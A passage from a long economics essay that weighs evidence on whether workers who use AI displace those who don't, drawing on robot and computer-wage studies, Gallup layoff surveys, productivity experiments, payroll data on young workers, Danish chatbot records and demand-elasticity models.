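The Dutch robot study records many workers' occupations and suggests that their tasks mattered more to their pay than whether their employer had robots. After a firm adopted robots, hourly pay fell by about 5 per cent for blue-collar workers in routine jobs and rose by about 3 per cent for everyone else. At least half of these changes disappeared when Acemoglu and colleagues compared the same people before and after adoption, because adopters had already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that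 robots could not do. The remaining fall for routine workers, about 1 per cent, is too small to be sure of, but their pay clearly fell behind that of their colleagues.

Much the same happened at firms without robots whose competitors adopted them. Routine workers, such as welders, fell behind their colleagues in pay, while workers in other jobs earned more. Acemoglu and his co-authors think this is because adopters were hiring more engineers, managers and other workers whom robots could not replace, so every firm had to pay more to keep them.

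In the same study, total hours at adopters rose by 4.3 per cent, but the hours of their existing workers fell by about 2 per cent. The total includes new recruits, so a firm's growth can hide losses among the workers it already had. Strict Dutch rules on dismissal probably limited those losses.

The same robot can therefore displace workers both directly and through competition. It takes over welding at the firm that buys it, which cuts its welders' hours and hires sales staff and technicians. That firm then undercuts a competitor, which lays off its own welders. Learning to program robots might have helped some of the welders at the first firm, but the competitor had no robot to program.

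### Firms that adopt AI

Many studies published in 2025 and 2026 examine AI and employment at firms, but hardly any measure how a firm's adoption of AI affects employment at its competitors. Most compare adopters with non-adopters in general or survey managers about their own firms.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (October 2025) examined the résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for somebody to integrate generative AI into its work. After adoption, junior employment fell sharply at these firms relative to non-adopters, while senior employment did not. The fall came mainly from slower hiring, so many of those affected were never hired. If AI displaced junior staff mainly by letting adopters take work from other firms, one would expect junior employment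 to fall more at the non-adopters. The finding doesn't rule out such competition, because non-adopters could also have been losing junior jobs, only more slowly.

A study of nearly 22,000 American companies suggests the opposite. According to WICPA's *Research suggests jobs may be safer at companies that embrace AI* (2026), an article from an accountants' institute, firms that spent more on AI grew their workforce by an average of 10 per cent over the two years after introducing it, and the biggest spenders increased entry-level hiring by 12 per cent. But many of the adopters were fast-growing firms with venture capital. A start-up that has just raised money is likely to hire people and buy AI at the same time, like the parts maker with the new contract.

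*Firm Data on AI* surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives, who on balance expected AI to cause small job losses in the near term. These answers are a poor guide to jobs lost when firms using AI take customers from rivals. An executive whose firm wins customers with AI has no reason to know how many people a rival laid off, and the rival's executive may blame the lost sales on something else.

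How a firm uses AI seems to matter more for employment than whether it uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed American survey data and found that only 2 per cent of firms using AI reported cutting employment because of it. Employment did tend to fall at firms that had built AI into more of their business functions or invested more in it. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks showed no such link once the analysis controlled for those two factors. This resembles the Dutch contrast between automation and computers, but it is a correlation and might reflect the kinds of firms that adopt AI most extensively. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) also found that, between 2010 and 2023, American firms' demand for labour fell in tasks more exposed to AI.

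Job losses outside the adopting firm can occur at its suppliers as well as its competitors. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, found that some firms replaced outsourced work with AI services at a fraction of the cost. The suppliers lost that work because their customers used AI themselves, as Jason Colavito's client did, not because a rival undercut them. A study that only counted jobs at adopting and non-adopting firms might record this as a loss at a non-adopter, where it could look like business stealing.

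Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that early-career jobs declined in occupations exposed to AI, but that the firms adopting AI did not drive the decline. Competition from adopters could produce this pattern by shrinking employment at other firms, but so could a cause unrelated to AI, such as a downturn in the industries that hire many young programmers.

A proper test would need to measure how much each firm's markets overlap with those of AI adopters, as the French study did for robots. But AI adopters are harder to identify, and reported adoption rates vary widely. In *Firm Data on AI*, 69 per cent of firms were using it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites a Census Bureau figure of 19.8 per cent of American firms in April 2026, and found that in 2025 only 11 per cent of the largest listed American companies had integrated AI deeply into their business.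 Employees also use AI at firms that have not officially adopted it, as Bonney and colleagues note, so a firm counted as a non-adopter may have many employees who use it.

It may also be too early to find AI adopters taking much business from their rivals, because adopters may not yet have much of an advantage. Yu and colleagues studied large companies and found that those furthest ahead with AI had higher profit margins than the others, but no higher revenue per employee.

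## Whether workers who use AI keep jobs that others lose

The saying is about people rather than firms, so the most direct test is to compare workers who use AI with similar workers who don't and see which lose their jobs. Economists made similar comparisons, mostly of pay, when computers reached offices in the 1980s, and soon found that such comparisons can easily mislead.

### Computers, pencils and pay

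*How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1993) used American surveys from 1984 and 1989 that asked people whether they used a computer at work. By 1989, 37 per cent of workers did, and they earned 38 per cent more an hour than those who didn't. Much of this gap arose because computer users had more education and worked in better-paid occupations and industries. When Krueger allowed for such differences, the gap was roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

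Employers might still have given computers to their ablest staff, who would have earned more anyway. Krueger tested for this in several ways. If computer use was only a sign of ability, people who used a computer only at home should have earned about as much as people who used one only at work. In 1989 the home users earned 7 per cent more than people who used no computer, and the work users earned about 18 per cent more. Secretaries who used a computer earned about 9 per cent more than secretaries who did not. In a survey of young people who had left education after high school, accounting for grades and test scores barely changed the pay gap between computer users and others.

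Krueger telephoned temporary employment agencies. They quoted a typical hourly rate of $12.77 for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical secretary without them. He tentatively concluded that the skills themselves raised pay.

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The returns to computer use revisited*, repeated the exercise with three large German surveys. Computer users earned more in Germany too, by about as much as in America. But so did people who used calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils at work. Almost everybody can use a pencil, so employers are unlikely to pay extra for the skill. People who write at work tend to have better-paid jobs. The same may be true of people who use computers, so this method could show a reward for computer use even if there is none.

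Because workers who used pencils also earned more, comparing the wages of computer users and non-users couldn't settle whether computer skills raised pay. In German data from 1998–99, computer users still earned a premium, but pencil users no longer did.

A better approach is to follow the same people before and after they get the tool, as *New Technologies, Wages and Worker Selection* (Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz, 1997) did in France. Computer users earned 15 to 20 per cent more than non-users, but they already earned more before they had computers. Using a computer raised their pay by only about 2 per cent, and by 4 per cent at most.

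The French study's second result is more favourable to the saying. Computer users were less likely to lose their jobs as long as a downturn didn't last too long, even after the researchers controlled for selection. An employer who won't pay extra for a skill may still prefer to keep the people who have it through a short downturn.

### Gallup's laid-off workers

The American polling company Gallup has looked at whether using AI gives workers similar protection. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don't embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*, Gallup's February 2026 survey covered more than 23,000 workers, including 660 who were unemployed because their employers had eliminated their jobs.

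James and Pendell report in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* that 62 per cent of laid-off workers had used AI once a year or less, compared with 50 per cent of people in work. These figures imply that such non-users were about 1.6 times as likely as users to have been laid off.

The gap was wider in the technology industry, where workers who used AI less than once a month had an 18 per cent probability of having lost their jobs, compared with 6 per cent for those who used it more. These figures are predictions from a statistical model rather than simple counts, and they depend on few people. Only 13 per cent of the 660 laid-off workers, or about 85, had worked in technology.

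The overall pattern held after Gallup accounted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff, but Gallup did not account for occupation, employer or performance. If a software company stopped growing and dismissed its recruiters, who had used AI less than its engineers, the survey would count them as tech workers who rarely used AI and lost their jobs, even though AI played no part in the layoffs. James and Pendell acknowledge that differences in skill, type of role or something else they did not measure could explain the result.

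Gallup's own figures weaken another possible explanation, that non-users worked for companies in more trouble. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that 23 per cent of employees at organisations that had adopted AI said their employer was cutting staff, compared with 16 per cent elsewhere. People who use AI at work presumably tend to work at such organisations, yet fewer of them were out of a job. The adopters were also hiring more, however, so the figures don't rule this explanation out.

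Gallup identified laid-off workers by asking unemployed people why they were unemployed, so anyone who had lost a job and already found another counted as employed. Suppose employers dismiss five AI users and five non-users every month, but the users find new jobs after two months and the non-users after four. At any time, about 10 users and 20 non-users would be out of work, and non-users would look twice as likely to lose their jobs in a survey like Gallup's. Learning AI would still have helped workers in this example, but by shortening their unemployment rather than preventing it.

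Only 1 per cent of the laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the main reason for losing their jobs. Most gave reasons such as restructuring or cost-cutting. But in one month of 2026, companies cited AI for about 40 per cent of job cuts, more than any other reason, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported by The Spokesman-Review. Workers may not know why their employer chose them, and companies may prefer to blame AI instead of poor sales. Neither figure shows how many people lost work to a colleague who used AI, because a worker displaced this way would have no particular reason to name the technology.

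Gallup's survey gives some reason to think that workers who lost their jobs might have kept them by using AI, but it doesn't show whether anyone else's use of AI caused the losses.

### Whether AI users get more done

Jim Harter, Gallup's chief workplace scientist, suggested that employers might keep workers who use AI because those workers get more done, or simply because employers are watching how often people use it.

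Experiments mostly support the first. *AI and jobs*, a research review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that AI raised output by 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and by 15 to 30 per cent in workplace experiments. Three well-known studies illustrate these results.

Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40 per cent faster, and evaluators rated their work 18 per cent better. The gap between strong and weak writers also narrowed.

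Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Inexperienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

Becker and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks for 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the misjudgement is a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

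If weaker workers gain most, using AI matters less to job security than the saying implies. Suppose AI lifts a weak support agent from 6 cases an hour to 8 and leaves a strong agent at 12. An employer who had to dismiss one of them would keep the strong agent, even if that agent refused to use AI. The saying is more accurate for two people who were equally good to begin with, like the two clerks who earned the same wage when only one used the new program.

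The weaker workers' gains may not last, either. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that some of these gains seem to come from "passive pasting", in which people hand in the AI's answer unchanged. Someone who does this will look much more productive in an experiment, but an employer who notices could get the same answer from the AI without them.

The pattern is also less clear for complex tasks, where weaker workers gained most in some studies and stronger workers in others. More than 70 per cent of the experiments in the review used simple, well-defined tasks.

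### Employers who hire, grade and dismiss by AI use

Some employers now expect staff to use AI, without waiting for differences in output to appear. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop company Shopify, told staff in a memo that using AI was now a "baseline expectation" and that teams asking for more people must first show why AI couldn't do the work. In effect, he warned employees about both kinds of displacement, since those who didn't use AI would fall short of the company's expectations, and AI might fill the next vacancy whether or not they used it.

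Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools, called in those who hadn't, and fired those who had no good reason for not doing so. They lost their jobs for not using AI, but probably not because colleagues using it had outperformed them, since a week is too short to compare their work.

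Other companies require employees to spend a set amount of time on AI platforms or to use a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Harter thinks employers should ask whether people are more productive instead of judging them by such counts, because people will overuse the tools to improve their scores. Stoller's *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives them no credit for the time it saves.

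Rules like these can make the saying true even where AI is of little use. If a company dismisses everyone who misses a token target, AI users will keep their jobs and others will lose them. A later survey would correctly find that non-users had been more likely to lose their jobs. The advice to use AI would also be sound, at least for people at that company.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites an estimate from the National Association of Colleges and Employers that 35 per cent of American entry-level job advertisements required AI skills in 2026. But the skills an employer advertises for may not decide who is hired. A better test would be to send employers pairs of applications that were identical except that one mentioned AI skills, and compare how many interviews each version received. Krueger's agencies did more than ask for computer skills, since 84 per cent of them tested applicants.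 They also trained many temporary workers at their own expense, which they are unlikely to have done unless clients valued the skills.

Employees who use AI well don't always want their employer to know. *The question behind AI panic* (Trattner, 2026) cites a survey of 6,000 computer-based workers by the AI company Glean. Of those who said AI helped them get more done and do it better, 36 per cent hid how much it helped. In Trattner's example, an employee finishes an afternoon's work in an hour. Explaining how might win the employee a promotion, or it might make the boss wonder whether a team of three could be cut to one person.

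Trattner compares this to a habit that Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American advocate of "scientific management", described in 1911. Factory workers on piece rates deliberately worked slowly, because an employer who discovered how many items they could make would cut the pay for each one. Taylor wanted to end this practice, but admitted to his own workers that he would do the same in their place.

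Keeping quiet is also risky, because a colleague may show the boss the same shortcut first. As with the insurer that needed only 100 reports a month, using AI may make each person's job safer even though the team as a whole would be safer if nobody used it.

### Freelancers and their clients

The saying should fit online freelance platforms better than offices, because freelancers compete openly for each job and choose their own tools, and clients can switch to someone else without dismissing anyone. If AI users are taking work from non-users anywhere, it should be happening on these platforms.

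Most research on these platforms has looked at the jobs clients offer. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 per cent. Competition between freelancers can't easily explain this fall, because when a translator with AI wins a job from one without it, the client has still posted one job and hired one translator. Some clients have presumably stopped hiring freelancers for this work, like Jason Colavito's client, who turned to AI instead.

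Competition could still have affected pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI's risks, cites a study of one platform four months after the release of ChatGPT. Writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent, so the average job paid about 3 per cent less. Freelancers who worked faster with AI may have lowered their prices and forced others to do the same, as on Cochrane's treadmill. Or clients may have drafted the text themselves and paid freelancers only to correct it.

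Demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent after ChatGPT's release, according to other research in the same report. This helped people who could build AI systems, but access to a chatbot doesn't make a translator a machine-learning programmer. Beginners did worse than others even in work that AI complements, where demand for them fell, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

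These figures don't separate freelancers who used AI from those who didn't, so some users may well have gained at the expense of non-users within a shrinking market.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the saying concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The firms they followed together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could help people do much faster, and divided them into five groups.

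Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

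Employers mostly created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Gallup's survey would therefore have missed many of those affected, because they were never hired and so could not be laid off.

If AI users were displacing non-users, one would expect the losses to fall on the age group that uses AI least. The payroll records don't show who uses AI, but there is little sign that young workers use it least. In an earlier paper on ChatGPT in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that its use was most common among younger and less experienced workers. With office computers, by contrast, Krueger was surprised to find that workers aged 40 to 54 were more likely to be users than those in their late teens and early twenties.

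Some young people may still not use AI, and employers who ask for AI skills may turn them down. That would affect which young people get jobs, but it wouldn't explain why there are fewer jobs for them. If an employer has ten vacancies and 35 applicants, requiring AI skills changes which ten people it hires. The payroll records suggest that the number of jobs has fallen, as if that employer now had eight vacancies.

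A defender of the saying can reply that the "somebody using AI" is an experienced colleague. A senior lawyer who used to give research to a trainee may now do it with AI in less time than it took to explain the assignment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a pattern that fits this reply. Employment fell among young workers whose occupations depend on codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures and which AI reproduces well. It rose among experienced workers whose occupations depend more on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice.

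If this explanation is right, the saying may be partly correct about the cause, because a person with AI now does the trainee's work. But it is little help as advice, because a trainee who is excellent with AI still lacks the ten years of practice that make the senior lawyer worth keeping. Some young people also compete with experienced applicants for the jobs that remain. *The Capability Transfer* cites figures from the job site Indeed for May 2026, in which people with at least ten years' experience were the largest group of applicants for entry-level jobs, at 30 per cent.

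This seems at odds with the experiments, in which beginners often gained most from AI. If AI lets a beginner work almost as well as somebody with experience, for less pay, employers should want more beginners. Perhaps they would if a person still had to do the work. But where AI can do most of what a beginner does, an employer may prefer to give the AI to somebody who can check its work rather than hire a beginner.

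The type of use seems to matter as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a classification of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over. Where people work through tasks with AI, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Since the conversations come from people using AI, the occupations where young workers' employment fell were also ones where AI was being used.

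### Other explanations for the young workers' losses

AI may not have caused all of this, or even most of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and caution that the gap shrinks when they allow for how much education each occupation requires, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They also note that exposed and less exposed occupations had already followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

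The usual alternative explanation, that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and stopped when interest rates rose, probably accounts for part of the decline. But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They add that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a correction of the earlier boom.

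Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern in public data. They compared the change in young workers' employment in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. Government records of employment by industry showed a relative fall of about 16 per cent by the end of 2025. A household survey showed a relative fall of about 12 per cent by September 2026, but only 2 per cent when they weighted the data differently.

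Meng and Chen then applied the same method to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and found falls of about 15 and 18 per cent, which AI chatbots could not have caused. Employers who are worried about the future often stop recruiting, and the people they would have recruited are young. The recent fall is still unusual because it was larger than is typical outside a downturn, and because employment among older workers in exposed industries held steady or rose slightly. In the earlier recessions, those workers lost jobs too. Meng and Chen conclude that they can't attribute the decline to AI from their data, but can't rule out that AI contributed.

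If AI did not contribute to the young workers' losses, those losses would still not support the saying, because rivals' use of AI could not have contributed to them either.

### What happened to chatbot users in Denmark

Danish records allow a test much closer to the ideal, because they show how individual users and non-users fared over time. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, accountancy, journalism, customer support and teaching. The paper links their answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

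The first result resembles Krueger's. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 per cent more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement, and users without encouragement earned about 4 per cent more. But in records from before ChatGPT existed, these users already earned just as much extra. After its release, their pay and hours did not rise relative to those of non-users, and the estimates rule out an average relative change of more than 2 per cent.

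Humlum and Vestergaard looked for larger effects among the people most likely to show them. They found none among workers who used chatbots every day, who had started using them within a year of ChatGPT's release, or who said they saved more than an hour a day. They also found none in occupations such as marketing and software development, where employers can adjust individual pay fairly freely. When asked, 97.7 per cent of users and 99.5 per cent of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

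If AI users had been taking work from non-users on any scale, the two groups' hours should have diverged. The Danish evidence therefore counts against the saying as a description of the first two years, and against widespread direct displacement in these occupations in that period.

However, the test can miss job losses. Everybody in the survey was working in one of the 11 occupations when the researchers drew the sample in June 2024, so it would exclude a journalist who had refused to use ChatGPT, lost her job in 2023 and left the trade. For the people in the sample, the records capture job losses for only about six months after that date.

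Humlum and Vestergaard partly filled this gap by following everybody who had worked at these workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left, so their comparison covers people who lost their jobs early. Workers at places that encouraged chatbots fared no differently from workers at places that didn't. But because the comparison is between workplaces, it can't show whether the non-users at each one did worse than the users.

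In the Danish results, whether workers used chatbots also depended partly on their employers. Where employers did nothing about chatbots, 41 per cent of workers had tried them at work and 7 per cent used them daily. Those figures were 93 and 28 per cent where employers encouraged their use, bought a company version and provided training. Likewise, some non-users in Gallup's American survey may have had employers that offered no AI tools, rather than having refused to learn.

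Young workers' share of employment in Denmark fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots account for at most 0.14 points of that fall. The American figures extend a year and a half beyond the Danish ones, and the gap for young Americans widened during that time, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. By 2026 AI could also do much longer tasks than the chatbots the Danish workers used.

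The one difference between chatbot users and non-users was that users became more likely to change occupation after ChatGPT's release. They moved especially into IT support and, to some extent, office work. Newcomers to these jobs need no licence and can often choose their own tools. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few switched to affect the average. They may have used chatbots to do work they had little training for, or turned to chatbots because they were new and had a lot to learn. In the first case, some of them probably got jobs that would otherwise have gone to more experienced people, as the saying predicts, but the records don't show who else applied.

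## What happens to jobs once everyone uses the tool

A tool gives a worker an advantage only while other workers lack it. Once everyone has it, keeping a job depends on how many people the trade still needs.

Suppose 100 workers each make one unit a day, customers buy 100 units a day whatever the price, and a new tool lets each user make two. Employers keep only as many workers as they need and lay off non-users first.

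| Workers who use the tool | Users who lose their jobs | Non-users who lose their jobs | Total jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

If 50 of the 100 workers adopt the tool, the saying is right, because those 50 keep their jobs and the other 50 lose theirs. If all 100 adopt it, 50 people still lose their jobs, but all of them are users. Once half the workers have the tool, more workers learning it affects which people lose their jobs, but not how many.

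A survey taken when 75 workers had the tool would show that a third of the users and all 25 non-users were out of work. That makes non-users three times as likely to have lost their jobs, the same ratio as Gallup's estimate for the technology industry. But a government that trained all 25 non-users would not have saved any jobs.

### How much more customers buy

Customers usually buy more when a product gets cheaper, which can save some of these jobs or even add new ones. In the simplest case, labour is the only cost and the price falls in step with it. If a tool multiplies each worker's output by a, the price falls to 1/a of what it was. With a constant price elasticity of demand e, sales then grow by a factor of a^e. Each worker makes a times as much as before, so the number of jobs changes from L₀ to

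L = L₀ × a^e / a = L₀ × a^(e − 1)

When the tool doubles each worker's output, 100 jobs become 71 if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, stay at 100 if it is 1, and become 141 if it is 1.5. Since wages are the only cost here, the number of jobs rises and falls with total spending on the product. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 41 per cent more at half the price, so they spend 29 per cent less in total.

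The same tool can therefore destroy jobs in one trade and create them in another. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, uses this point against people who hope to design AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. He argues that the effect on workers depends on the economy, not on the technology. That goes a little too far, because if a tool needs no operator, extra sales don't create more jobs for operators.

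Demand is usually much more elastic for a single firm than for its whole trade, because a firm that cuts its price can take customers from rivals. An owner who buys the tool early may see sales triple and conclude that it creates jobs. Once every firm has cut its price, firms can no longer win customers from each other this way, and sales grow only as much as the trade's elasticity allows. This is one reason firms with robots could grow while employment in their industry fell.

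The formula also leaves out the cost of the tool, which matters most with so-so technologies. Suppose a unit used to cost 10 in wages, and the tool cuts this to 5 but costs 2 per unit to use. At an elasticity of 1.5, 100 jobs become 85, rather than the 141 the formula gives.

Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet radiologists are so scarce that some hospitals have backlogs of over a month. An ageing population needs more scans, so the shortage is weak evidence on whether cheaper scan reading creates work for radiologists.

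The formula does not count jobs outside the trade either. Customers who spend less on one product can spend more on others, and cheap yarn once created work for weavers. The formula also leaves out the reinstatement effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe.

The assumption that extra output needs people may be the least safe one for AI. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems compete for vacancies at 70 per cent of the human wage. With an elasticity of 1.5, which would add jobs in the formula, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. The firms expanded, but AI filled more than a third of the positions. Unemployment rose by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 at 8. These are elasticities for individual firms, and few whole trades could have one as high as 8. The simulation also keeps wages fixed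 and uses numbers chosen for illustration, so its results are not estimates for any real economy.

### Bank tellers and bookkeepers

People who expect automation to create jobs often cite bank tellers. American banks began to install cash machines around 1970, and by 2010 there were about 400,000. Between 1980 and 2010, the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 to 550,000, according to the labour economist David Autor in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). But the American workforce grew faster, so tellers became a smaller share of it.

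James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) explains how this happened. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. Tellers also spent less time counting out cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

With 35 per cent fewer tellers per branch and 43 per cent more branches, however, urban banks would have had about 7 per cent fewer tellers overall (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). The new branches made up for most of the loss, and any national increase must have come from other places or other years. Banks opened more branches partly because branches were cheaper, but also because American governments were lifting old restrictions on where they could open them.

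Then the number of tellers fell, to around 350,000 by 2023 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Customers had started to bank by computer and telephone, and banks were closing branches. Cash machines had taken over one of the tellers' tasks and made branches cheaper to run, which gave banks a reason to open more. Banking apps removed the need to visit a branch, so even cheaper branches no longer brought in enough customers to justify opening more.

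Tellers kept their jobs for so long because banks wanted more branches, and they lost them when banks wanted fewer. Learning the new tool could not have protected them at either stage, because customers, not tellers, used it.

After spreadsheets arrived, clerical jobs in accounting declined while the number of accountants grew. Before VisiCalc went on sale in 1979, changing one number in a budget could mean recalculating a whole sheet of paper by hand. A spreadsheet made those changes immediately. In 2015, the American radio programme Planet Money counted about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks than in 1980, and about 600,000 more accountants.

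A likely explanation is that demand for the clerks' arithmetic was inelastic, since a company needs only one set of accounts, however cheap they become. But a manager who could find out in minutes how a higher interest rate would affect profits would want to ask many more such questions, and accountants could answer them. The spreadsheet doesn't account for the whole change, since other accounting software also replaced clerks, and a larger economy would have needed more accountants anyway.

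The two figures add up to a gain of 200,000 jobs, but that was little help to a clerk who lacked the qualifications to become an accountant. The figures also don't show whether clerks who learned to use spreadsheets kept their jobs longer than those who didn't.

### When customers have enough

The elasticity of demand can change as a product gets cheaper. Bessen examined this in *Automation and Jobs* (2019), using long records for American cotton textiles, steel and cars. In each industry, employment grew for decades while productivity rose quickly, but employment later fell while productivity was still rising.

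Bessen's explanation starts with the different uses people have for a product. When cloth was expensive, many people owned few clothes, and each fall in price let them buy more of the clothes they wanted. As prices fell further, they also bought curtains and upholstery. Eventually most people had about as much cloth as they could use, and further price cuts increased sales only a little. In nineteenth-century America, machines removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs grew. Twentieth-century improvements were smaller, but employment fell, although imports caused some of the later job losses.

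The formula reproduces this pattern if the elasticity falls over time. Suppose a trade with 100 workers doubles its productivity four times, with an elasticity of 1.5 during the first doubling, 1 during the second and 0.5 during the last two. Employment rises from 100 to 141, stays there, then falls to 100 and finally to 71. Whether workers had good reason to believe that machines create jobs or destroy them would depend on whether they joined during the first doubling or the third.

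Demand for food had already become inelastic before tractors spread, which is why the treadmill was so hard on farmers. With AI, the effect on jobs depends on how much unmet demand there is for each product. Many small firms might commission software if it cost a tenth as much, so demand for programming may still have a lot of room to grow. But a company must file one tax return a year, and halving the price would not make it file more. Past elasticities are a poor guide because nobody has observed demand at prices so far below today's.

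### The layoff trap

We have so far assumed that customers' incomes stay the same when the tool changes prices. But most customers are also workers. If many industries replace staff with the tool at once, people may have less to spend, and every firm could lose sales.

Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a model in which firms automate too much, even if all of them foresee the consequences. In the model, identical firms sell to the same customers. Each firm can replace a worker with AI and save the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The worker then has less to spend, and the lost sales are spread equally across all the firms.

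In a simple example, ten firms pay a wage of 10 for a job that AI would do for 4, so automating it saves 6. Workers spend 8 of their 10 on these firms' products, and those who lose their jobs find no other income. When one firm automates a job, total sales fall by 8, but that firm's own sales fall by only 0.8. The table shows how a firm's profit changes if each firm has one such job.

| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine automate |
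|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its worker | 0 | −7.2 |
| This firm automates | +5.2 | −2.0 |

Each firm gains 5.2 by automating, whatever the others do, so all ten automate and each ends up 2 worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. A promise to hold back would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it. A single firm with no competitors would bear the whole loss of 8 to save 6, so it would keep its workers.

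In less extreme versions of the model, some automation is good for everyone, but competing firms still automate more than that. The excess grows with the number of competitors, because each bears a smaller share of the lost sales. It also grows as AI becomes more productive, because each firm hopes to win customers by producing more than its rivals, and those gains cancel out when they all do it.

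The remedy in the model is a tax on each automated job equal to the loss that automating it imposes on other firms, which is 7.2 in the example. The firm would then lose 2 by automating, so it would keep its worker. Retraining helps to the extent that it gets people into new jobs, and giving workers shares in their firms helps a little. A universal basic income or a tax on profits doesn't change how much firms automate, because neither changes which choice earns a firm more.

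In March 2026 Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that falling wages and the entry of new firms "cannot eliminate" the problem. In their November 2026 revision, they say more cautiously that these need not eliminate it.

Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI* finds Marx's argument about competition in the model. It adds Keynes's point that wages are a cost to one business but income for the customers of others. It also considers a tax too weak a response. Marx's competitors adopt a machine because they would otherwise go under, whereas the model's firms would automate even if no rival did. In both accounts, the saying that people using AI displace people without it misses the main problem, which is that workers lose their jobs even when every firm has the tool.

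### Where the lost wages go

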